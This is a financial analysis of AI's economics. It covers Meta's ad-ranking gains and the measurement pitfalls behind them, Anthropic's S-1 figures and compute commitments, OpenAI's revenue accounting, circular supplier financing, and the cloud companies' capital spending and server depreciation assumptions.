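| Q4 2025 | GEM, with twice as many chips and a new design | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook; over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| Q1 2026 | Lattice and GEM | Over 6% higher conversion rate for ads that aim to bring people to a web page |
| Q2 2026 | GEM and new models of users' interests | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

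The late-2025 figures come from PPC Land, which also reported the first-quarter results. They can't simply be added together, because they cover different apps and kinds of ads and use different measures. Companies tend to announce their most successful tests.

If advertisers kept paying the same amount for each conversion, the 15.7% improvement in conversions would by itself raise Facebook's price per ad by 15.7%. Across all of Meta's apps, the price per ad rose only 12% that quarter, even though the economy and exchange rates also pushed it up. Either new, lower-priced ad space offset much of the gain, or the improvement applied to only some ads, or many of the conversions would have happened without the ads.

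Tests of this kind can also overstate revenue gains when both groups of users draw on the same advertiser's budget. Suppose an advertiser has $100 to spend, and Meta uses a new model for half of its users. If the new model wins more auctions, the advertiser might spend $60 on that half and $40 on the other. The test would appear to show a 50% increase in revenue, although the advertiser still spent $100 in total. Platforms can avoid this by splitting each advertiser's budget between the two halves, but Meta hasn't disclosed enough about its tests to show whether it did.

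In its latest example, Meta said that advertisers who followed recommendations from its AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and spent 9% more than similar businesses that didn't. The assistant may not have caused these differences, since businesses that follow advice may already be growing faster or paying more attention to their campaigns. The 5% and 9% figures also seem to come from separate comparisons, because 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion would require only 5% more spending.

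### When a test picks the wrong winner

Advertisers often run their own tests. They upload two ads, the platform randomly splits its users into two groups, and the ad with more clicks wins. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz argue in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* that such a test can pick the worse ad, because the platform still chooses which users in each group see its ad. They call this problem *divergent delivery*.

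Suppose ad A gets clicks from 2% of students and 6% of retirees, while ad B gets clicks from 3% of students and 7% of retirees. B does better with both groups. But if the platform shows A to four retirees for every student, and B to four students for every retiree, A's overall rate is 5.2% and B's is 3.8%. The advertiser would wrongly conclude that A is the better ad, when its rate is higher only because it was shown mostly to retirees, who click more.

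This means that AdLlama's additional clicks could have come partly from Meta's software sending the ads to different people. That makes little difference to Meta's income, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI writes more persuasive ads. The random assignment of advertisers in the AdLlama study is still valid, as are experiments that compare people who can see an ad with a random group who can't, such as the one by Wernerfelt and his colleagues.

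### Sales that would have happened anyway

*Incrementality* is the share of an ad's apparent results that the ad actually caused. Better prediction of who will buy doesn't always increase it. Suppose 31% of people who have already put shoes in an online basket buy them after seeing an ad, but 30% would have bought them anyway. Among people who have never heard of the shop, 3% buy after seeing the ad and 1% would have bought anyway. Software that targets likely buyers will show the ad to the people with shoes in their baskets. For every 100 of them, the advertising platform can report 31 sales, although the ad caused only one. Showing the ad to 100 people who had never heard of the shop would have caused two.

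eBay found an extreme case when it experimented with its Google advertising. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis described in 2015 how the company stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name. Almost all the visitors it lost came back through the free search results. eBay also turned off its other search ads in randomly chosen regions, and its sales hardly fell. The researchers estimated that these ads had brought back only 37 cents for each dollar spent. eBay was already famous, however, and the ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, so a small shop could expect better results.

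Ordinary statistics can't easily correct for such sales. In *Close Enough?*, Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer compared 663 randomized experiments at Facebook with estimates from the same data that didn't use the randomization. In the typical experiment, ads increased purchases and similar actions by 5%. The better of two advanced statistical methods estimated a 24% increase, even though it used thousands of facts about each user.

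Incrementality has little effect on Meta's revenue in the short run, because advertisers pay for the results they think they are getting. It matters more for whether the growth can last, because an advertiser that discovers its ads cause few sales will cut its spending, as eBay did, even if the reported numbers look good.

### A rough estimate

No published experiment measures how much of Meta's annual growth AI caused, but the evidence is enough to estimate a rough range for the third quarter of 2026.

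| | Total growth | AI's contribution, low estimate | AI's contribution, high estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Impressions | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Price per ad | 14% | 4% | 11% |
| Ad revenue | 25% | 7% | 19% |
| Additional revenue in the quarter | $13.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $9.4 billion |

AI probably caused between a quarter and three-quarters of the growth. The low estimate assumes that new users, new advertising space and a stronger economy caused most of it, while the high estimate assumes that Meta's explanation is largely correct. Most of AI's contribution came from ranking AI. Generative tools for making ads probably added no more than a few percentage points.

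The estimate compares Meta's actual systems with last year's and assumes that competitors' systems improved as they did. If Meta had not improved its own, it might have lost advertisers to Google, TikTok or AppLovin. But part of Meta's gain is money that advertisers moved from those companies or from television, so AI has increased total advertising spending by less than it has increased Meta's revenue.

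### Ads in AI assistants

AI could also take advertising away from Meta and Google. People often tell an AI assistant exactly what they want to buy and how much they can spend, which makes these conversations valuable to advertisers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for Americans who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. It said ads would not influence the chatbot's answers.

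The threat to Google is financially small so far. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue from all sources was about a sixth of what Google earned from Search and related services. The greater danger is that people will stop searching when an assistant gives them better answers. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told CNBC that this could hurt Google's advertising business. Google says searches, including searches for things to buy, are still increasing.

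Shopping agents could be a bigger problem for Meta, because they don't browse Instagram or buy on impulse after seeing a picture. Meta has responded with its own agent, Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in its first six weeks. About a quarter of them used it on a typical day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was above $200. Meta could charge shops a fee for these sales, but it has not reported any revenue from Muse, which has less than a thousandth as many daily users as Meta's other apps. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads in many countries.

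### Fewer clicks from AI search answers

Google now answers many searches with an AI summary above the ordinary results. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

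The comparison isn't an experiment. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people who ask a simple question may not need to visit a website. Google called the study's method flawed and said its total clicks to websites had been fairly stable. Pew counted clicks on ordinary results, which earn Google nothing, so the loss falls first on publishers. Google has said that searches with AI summaries bring in about as much advertising revenue as searches without them.

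The latest results raise some doubt about this. Searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, yet search revenue growth slowed from 17% to 12%. If searches grew by more than 12%, Google earned less from each one, but Alphabet didn't publish that growth rate. A fall in revenue per search could mean that people clicked fewer ads, or that they asked more questions with no commercial purpose, such as help with homework.

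### Antitrust remedies against Google

Two American judges have ruled that Google illegally protected monopolies. Amit Mehta ruled against it in August 2024 over internet search, and Leonie Brinkema did so in April 2025 over the technology that websites use to sell advertising space.

The government wanted Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, partly because AI companies had become serious competitors. He let Google keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, but banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data. Google objected that sharing the data would endanger users' privacy and help rivals copy its work. Both sides have appealed. If the order survives, it may mainly help companies such as OpenAI build better search products, which would add to the threat Google faces from AI assistants.

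In the second case, the government asked the court to make Google sell AdX, its exchange for advertising space on other companies' websites. Google offered instead to make its tools work better with competitors' products. Less of Google's profit is at stake in this case. Ads on other companies' websites and apps brought in about $30 billion in 2024, or 11% of its advertising revenue, and Google paid most of that to the owners of the sites. A sale would hardly affect the ads on Search or YouTube.

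### What would settle the question

Meta could measure AI's effect directly by keeping last year's ranking models running for a random group of users and having advertisers set a separate budget for that group. After a year, the difference in revenue would show how much the new models added. Meta may already have such data, since technology companies often keep small groups of users on older systems. An outside auditor could check the result without publishing details of the models.

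Advertisers need a different measure, the cost of each additional customer. Meta's price per ad rose 14% in a year. If each ad also caused at least 14% more sales, the improvement from AI offset the higher price, and advertisers have a good reason to keep spending. If each ad caused only 5% more, the cost of an additional sale rose by almost 9%, and the price rose because advertisers were competing for space or relying on misleading measurements. Repeating large experiments like the one by Wernerfelt and his colleagues each year, with the same kinds of advertisers, would show which is happening.

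The useful figures for Google are the number of searches, the number of ad clicks and the price per click. If ad clicks keep falling behind searches while the price per click stays flat, AI answers are probably reducing Google's income. If the price per click rises enough to make up the difference, AI may be sending advertisers fewer but more valuable customers.

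## Whether end customers will pay for the computing

Meta can pay for its chips out of its advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. They have signed computing contracts worth more than $1.5 trillion, and the money has to come from their customers or from investors. If customers pay, the gains of cloud providers and chip makers rest on real demand, but if the money comes from investors, those gains could end when investors lose interest.

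### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The main documents are its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, and a November 2 amendment that added third-quarter results.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year earlier, it had spent about twice its revenue on these (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic had reserved much of its capacity in advance, so its costs rose slowly while its sales multiplied. It still made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but the result varied widely from quarter to quarter.

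| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Share of revenue | about 70% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Expensive short-term computing contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter loss. So did a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, Rijo reports. Anthropic paid no cash for the matching that quarter, and without the charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin that excludes both this charge and stock-based pay. That margin fell from 19% to 15%.

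Price cuts and discounts made Anthropic's third-quarter revenue about $600 million lower than it would have been at second-quarter prices. Revenue still grew 47%, and would have grown about 52% at the old prices. Competition has therefore cost Anthropic some revenue, but much less than increased use has added.

Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If investors had been paying for most of the computing, much more of that money would be gone. But these accounts don't yet include most of the computing Anthropic has promised to buy.

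### Why the commitment totals differ

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they count different contracts.

| Total | Source of the figures | What it includes |
|---:|---|---|
| $441 billion | October prospectus | Only the part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $518 billion | September draft | Contracts with six partners, including some it can cancel |
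| About $800 billion | October prospectus | A broad estimate of purchase contracts and leases |
| $895.4 billion | November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, including later ones |

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters obtained. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks it into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for AMD. About 80% of the total was firm, which matches the share left when xAI and AMD are excluded.

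A month later, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. This figure is lower than the one from September, even though the contracts had grown, because it leaves out everything Anthropic could cancel.

Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion covers much more. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, both as of June 30, plus about $245 billion of later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total at that point was lower.

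In November, Anthropic published its own total for its obligations, $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is for arrangements that are conditional or can still be cancelled, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so is firm, and is the best figure for what Anthropic must pay if its business does badly. Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out custom chips from Google's TPU line that it expects to use between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

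### Whom Anthropic has to pay

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
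| Broadcom-related lessors | about 161.2 | Five years per lease | After a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The amounts for the three cloud providers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure is from the September draft and may have changed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports rent of $125.2 billion, excluding interest, for chips that Anthropic will lease and place in data centers that other companies run for it. This is probably largely the same obligation as the Broadcom figure, since five years of interest would add tens of billions of dollars to the rent.

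Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay. If Anthropic promises to spend $100 and uses only $70 worth of computing, it still has to pay the other $30. But the providers can't collect this money until they deliver the capacity, and they have often been late.

SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, has a much weaker claim. Its parent, SpaceX, disclosed in a May 2026 filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic has since agreed to take much more capacity and expects its bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. Anthropic can stop paying if demand falls, and SpaceXAI can take the chips back if it wants them for its own models.

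Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts last 20 years, while its Broadcom leases last five. Anthropic could therefore still be paying for a gas-fired power plant after replacing the data center's chips three times. It also bears any increase in the plant's fuel costs.

### Customers can leave sooner

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, in June 2026 customers had contracted to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion that it had not yet earned. That is less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower prices to companies that commit to a minimum amount for several years.

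A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic more if it couldn't reduce its computing bill. If its third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been about $4.0 billion instead of $0.6 billion. If its computing costs had also fallen by 20%, the loss would have been about $2.0 billion.

About half of Anthropic's computing bill that quarter was for short-term capacity, which costs more but is easier to give up. As long-term contracts replace it, each unit of computing should get cheaper, but Anthropic will find it harder to cut spending in a downturn.

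Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, it would need about $120 billion in revenue that year. Growth of 24% a quarter would be enough, which is about half the rate it achieved in the third quarter of 2026.

The requirement gets harder to meet after the first year. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves payments averaging about $110 billion a year after the first. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $190 billion a year, nearly three times its latest quarterly revenue at an annual rate.

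For comparison, the United States has about 1.7 million software developers, who together earn roughly $225 billion a year. Anthropic sells to companies in many countries and for many kinds of work, so $190 billion isn't impossible. But it could hardly earn that much by selling coding tools to American companies alone.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Almost all of the money from the offering went to the company, which was selling about 97% of the shares itself, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It can therefore pay its suppliers for at least two years even if its sales disappoint. Prompt payment in 2027 will be good for the suppliers, but it won't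 prove that customers are covering the cost, because the money could come from investors.

### OpenAI's revenue: $50 billion or $70 billion?

OpenAI's position is weaker. Customers paid it $10.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than half its costs of about $21 billion, which exclude stock-based pay. 董 reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for the whole year.

OpenAI's three largest computing contracts total $688 billion. Bernstein's Mark Moerdler expects the company to spend $184 billion on computing in 2031. If that were 58% of its revenue, the latest share at Anthropic, OpenAI would need revenue of about $317 billion that year. Its revenue would have to grow by about 55% a year for five years.

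Investors briefly thought OpenAI was closer to this goal after *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion in late September. By OpenAI's usual method, the figure was about $50 billion. The higher number was an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

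Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners *gross*, including the partner's cut, while OpenAI counts some of its own *net*, excluding it. Accounting rules allow both, depending on who controls the sale and is responsible for the service.

The importance of the choice depends on how much of each sale the partner keeps. Suppose Amazon sells $100 of access to Claude and keeps $16, while Microsoft sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and keeps $80.

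| | Developer receives | Gross revenue | Net revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude through Amazon | $84 | $100 | $84 |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft | $20 | $100 | $20 |

Microsoft's $80 is only an illustration, but Amazon and Google do charge Anthropic close to $16. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through them and paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Net counting would have reduced Anthropic's revenue that year by about 8%, whereas gross counting raised OpenAI's figure by 40%, so OpenAI's partners probably keep a much larger share of what customers pay.

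OpenAI can't use its partners' share to pay for computing, so the $50 billion figure is the better measure of what it can afford. Even that is higher than OpenAI's actual revenue, because it is an annualized figure, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic reportedly had annualized revenue of more than $9 billion at the end of 2025 but actual revenue of about $4.6 billion for that year, and only the lower amount was available to pay the year's bills.

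*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic grew partly by taking business from OpenAI, but that can't explain the growth in their combined revenue.

### How much of the cloud backlog depends on two buyers

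Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle have a combined backlog of about $2.5 trillion. The table compares each company's backlog with the known value of its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| $ billion | Backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Share from both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon (AWS) | 578 | 138 | 110 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 45 | 44% |
| Alphabet | 561 | – | 121 | 22% |
| Oracle | 638 | 300 | – | 47% |
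| **Total** | **2,454** | **688** | **276** | **39%** |

These shares are rough estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic have already spent part of these amounts, and Anthropic increased some contracts around the end of the quarter, so the percentages for Amazon and Microsoft may be too high. Alphabet's could be far too low. If its backlog includes most of the TPU capacity that Anthropic plans to use from 2028, the two buyers' share of it is also above 40%.

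The cloud providers depend less on Anthropic for their present income. Sean estimates that its minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, only 6% of AWS's current revenue. The risk is greater for the data centers that providers are now building to serve these contracts. If either developer failed to pay, its suppliers would have to find other customers for that capacity.

If customers switched from ChatGPT to Claude, cloud providers as a group might lose little, because OpenAI would need less computing but Anthropic would need more. Oracle would suffer, because it relies mainly on OpenAI. Cloud providers would lose much more if customers moved to small open-weight models that need less computing, or if businesses cut their use of AI.

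### A circular deal, step by step

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. The agreements between Broadcom and Anthropic are a clear example:

1. Broadcom arranges for Anthropic to lease AI equipment, and Anthropic owes rent on it.
2. Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent.
3. Anthropic can use the loan to make its payments, so that money which began at Broadcom comes back as rent.
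4. Broadcom charges 9% interest and adds it to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.
5. Anthropic eventually has to repay the loan with money from customers or other investors.

Anthropic's customers don't have to pay anything until the last step. The loan makes the equipment easier for Anthropic to afford now but raises its total cost. If Anthropic borrowed $100 for rent and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $154. Broadcom makes a good profit if Anthropic succeeds, but could lose both a customer and the money it lent if Anthropic fails.

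Supplier financing covers only part of Anthropic's commitments, however. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide another $15 billion, while Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. With Broadcom's loan, that comes to up to $97 billion, or about 22% of the $437 billion that Anthropic has promised these four suppliers, and the rest has to come from other sources.

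The financing may also be hardest to get in a downturn, when Anthropic needs it most, because Google and Amazon have attached conditions that protect them as investors. Zinner reports that Google's further investment depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and that Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as computing capacity becomes available.

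Amazon's deal with OpenAI is more circular. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI increased its contract with AWS from $38 billion to $138 billion. So Amazon could supply more than a third of the money OpenAI has promised to pay AWS.

### Stakes in the developers and paper gains

Large technology companies own shares in the AI developers they sell to. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of it. In early 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, a few months after promising up to $10 billion to Anthropic. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors, though their agreements limit their stakes to 12% and 14.99% unless they waive the limits.

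According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through loans that could turn into shares. The right to convert the loans became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon added $9.5 billion to its pre-tax profit from its Anthropic investments without selling any of them. Alphabet recorded $10.7 billion of gains on shares in private companies that quarter, much of it probably from Anthropic.

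These are called *paper gains* because the owner receives no cash until it sells. Some of them have corresponding losses in Anthropic's accounts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026 came from the rising value of its convertible notes.

Microsoft records a share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so OpenAI's spending has often reduced Microsoft's net income. This investment lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025, then raised it by $7.6 billion in the next quarter because of OpenAI's reorganization. Microsoft also reports its earnings without these effects, which makes quarters easier to compare.

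Paper losses on their investments could make a downturn look worse than it is for the large companies' own businesses. If Anthropic's share price halved, Amazon and Google would report large losses on their stakes even if their cloud customers kept paying. But if the price fell because customers were leaving Anthropic, Amazon and Google would also lose cloud revenue.

### The Federal Trade Commission's report

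The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report on such partnerships in January 2025. Its staff examined confidential documents about Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own computing services. The cloud companies also received shares in the developers' revenue or profits, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did.

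In their report, the staff raised three concerns about competition. Other AI companies might find it harder to get computing and skilled engineers, the developers might find it too expensive to change cloud providers, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive technical or business information that their rivals couldn't get. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Changing providers now seems a smaller problem. OpenAI buys from several clouds, and Anthropic has spent years on software that lets it run Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, Forlini reports. The developers have also raised enough money to bargain with more suppliers than they could in 2024, when the FTC began its study.

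Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud providers could favor their own AI products when computing is scarce, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. They can see its prices and sales terms because they sell its models. In 2025 they also collected payments from its customers, and at the end of that year 60% of the money Anthropic was owed was due to come through Amazon and Google.

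### Ordinary vendor finance?

Defenders of these deals point out that suppliers have long lent money to their customers. General Motors founded a lending company in 1919 to help people buy its cars, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery also lend to their customers. A car loan is circular in the same way as Broadcom's, but few people object, because most drivers repay it from their wages. In November 2025, Nvidia told analysts that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue.

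Such lending went wrong for Lucent, which made equipment for telephone networks. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that bought its equipment. Winstar never had enough paying customers and went bankrupt in 2001, so Lucent had recorded sales to a company that could not pay for them. A supplier that lends this way depends on its customer earning enough from others to repay the loan.

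Anthropic's customers have been fairly willing to pay so far. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with 950 a year earlier. About 250 spent more than $10 million. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting those who left.

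These figures are more convincing because customers increased their spending when they could have switched to cheaper models. Companies can misjudge new technology for a while, but thousands of them are unlikely to have increased their bills so much without finding uses for it.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may still come from investors in the end. Cursor and other startups have used venture capital to cover part of what they pay for models. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own products, so a supplier's money can return to Anthropic as sales. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how much of its revenue comes from established businesses outside the technology industry.

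If startups spending investors' money supplied 25% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and all of them disappeared, Anthropic would lose about $4.2 billion in quarterly revenue. The remaining $12.7 billion would still have covered its $9.9 billion computing bill, but not its other costs. By this rough estimate, Anthropic would be in serious trouble without further fundraising, but most of the demand for its computing would be real.

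The defense is much weaker for OpenAI. In the third quarter, customer revenue covered about 48 cents of every dollar it spent, excluding stock-based pay. OpenAI may be able to close the gap, as Anthropic largely did within a year, but for now its suppliers depend on its ability to raise money. When the cloud companies that invest in OpenAI sell it computing, they are partly betting on its future.

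### Evidence to watch for

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI will provide an early test. Anthropic can't cancel them until January and March 2027. If it keeps paying $3.1 billion a month after that, it probably needs the capacity for its customers. If it leaves and replaces the chips with cheaper ones from Google or Amazon, that would help its profits. If it leaves and uses less computing overall, that would suggest that demand had fallen short.

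Anthropic's full-year 2027 accounts should give a clearer answer. If its computing costs fall below half of revenue as the new long-term contracts begin, without Anthropic drawing heavily on investors' money, customers will be paying for the larger capacity. If those costs rise above 70% of revenue for several quarters, Anthropic will have bought more capacity than its customers are willing to pay for. A single bad quarter would mean less, because new data centers can cost money for months before they bring in sales.

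The key measure for OpenAI is the share of its costs that customers cover, using net revenue and including stock-based pay. A steady rise from about 40% toward 100% would make its contracts much safer. If the share stays near half while its annual computing bill passes $100 billion, OpenAI will need to raise more than $50 billion a year from investors, and its suppliers will depend on those investors as much as on its customers.

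Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish revenue by type of customer, separating cloud suppliers and investor-funded startups from other businesses. If hospitals, banks and manufacturers renewed large contracts for several years at prices that covered the developers' costs, circular financing would be a minor concern. But investors would have good reason to doubt the backlog if those customers cut their budgets when discounts ended, even if the suppliers were still receiving every payment on time.

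## Whether profits and cash flow can carry the spending

Cloud companies have to pay for chips and buildings before customers can use them, so even a sound contract can leave them short of cash for years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta used to cover their construction with cash from their businesses, but by the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft still did.

### The plans for 2026

| $ billion | Capital expenditure, 2023 | Planned for 2026 | Yearly cash from operations |
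|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 48 | 220 | 168 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 195–205 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 175 | 160 |
| Meta | 28 | 135–145 | 129 |
| **Total** | **about 150** | **725–745** | **about 640** |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about five times as much as they did in 2023, and about $100 billion more than the cash their businesses bring in. The cash figures cover the year to September 2026 for Amazon and Alphabet, and 2025 for Microsoft. Meta's figure is the average of its last two quarters, scaled up to a full year.

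Not all of this money is for AI. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's plan includes robots, satellites and warehouses. Microsoft's total includes equipment on long leases, which it pays for over several years.

The plans also grew during the year. In February they came to about $650 billion, and each company expected to spend nearly as much as it had in the previous three years combined, or more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) reports that Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects technology industry spending to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

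### How useful lives change profit

Yearly depreciation on this spending depends on how long a company expects its servers to last. For example, a company might buy $100 billion of servers that earn $40 billion a year for six years, before depreciation.

| $ billion | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–6 | Six years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Profit before depreciation | 40.0 | 40.0 | 240 |
| Depreciation over six years | −16.7 | −16.7 | −100 |
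| **Profit with a six-year life** | **23.3** | **23.3** | **140** |
| Depreciation over three years | −33.3 | 0 | −100 |
| **Profit with a three-year life** | **6.7** | **40.0** | **140** |

The shorter depreciation period lowers profit by $16.7 billion a year, or 71%, for three years, and then raises it by $16.7 billion a year for the next three. Total profit is the same either way.

The choice becomes a serious problem if the servers stop earning after three years. The company will then have made only $20 billion in total. If it assumed a six-year life, it will have reported $70 billion of profit by then and will have to write off $50 billion of worthless servers at once.

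Long useful lives raise reported profit most while a company is expanding. If it buys $100 billion of servers every year, annual depreciation under the two methods differs by $16.7 billion in the first year and $50 billion in the third. The difference then shrinks, and disappears in the sixth year, when depreciation is $100 billion under both. The large technology companies are still in the early years of such a build-up, so their profits are unusually sensitive to the useful lives they assume.

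Much of the depreciation from Alphabet's recent spending is still to come. In the third quarter, its depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion, while its capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If Alphabet kept spending at that rate and put 60% into servers with six-year lives, depreciation on servers alone would eventually reach about $31 billion a quarter. The increase would be more than half of its current operating profit, so its revenue has to keep growing for profits not to fall.

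### Burry's charge

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits in this way. He wrote that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years, so companies buying its chips should not be lengthening the useful lives they assume for their equipment. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", the Albany Advertiser reports.

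Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He thought that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. Burry had bet against AI companies, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, put the bet at $1 billion.

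Companies publish this estimate and its effect on profit in their annual reports, so "fraud" is too strong a word. Burry's argument also has a gap, because a better chip doesn't stop an older one from working, though it does reduce what customers will pay for the older one.

If Burry is right about how long chips last, his $176 billion estimate is probably too low, because spending has grown so much since he made it. If 60% of the four companies' 2026 spending goes on chips and servers, that is about $440 billion. Depreciation would be about $80 billion a year if the equipment lasts five and a half years, and about $147 billion if it lasts three. Over three years, the difference would be about $200 billion on 2026 purchases alone.

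### What the companies assume

| | Useful life of servers | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 4 in steps between 2022 and 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Raised to 6 in 2024, then partly cut in 2025 |
| Oracle | At least 5 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |

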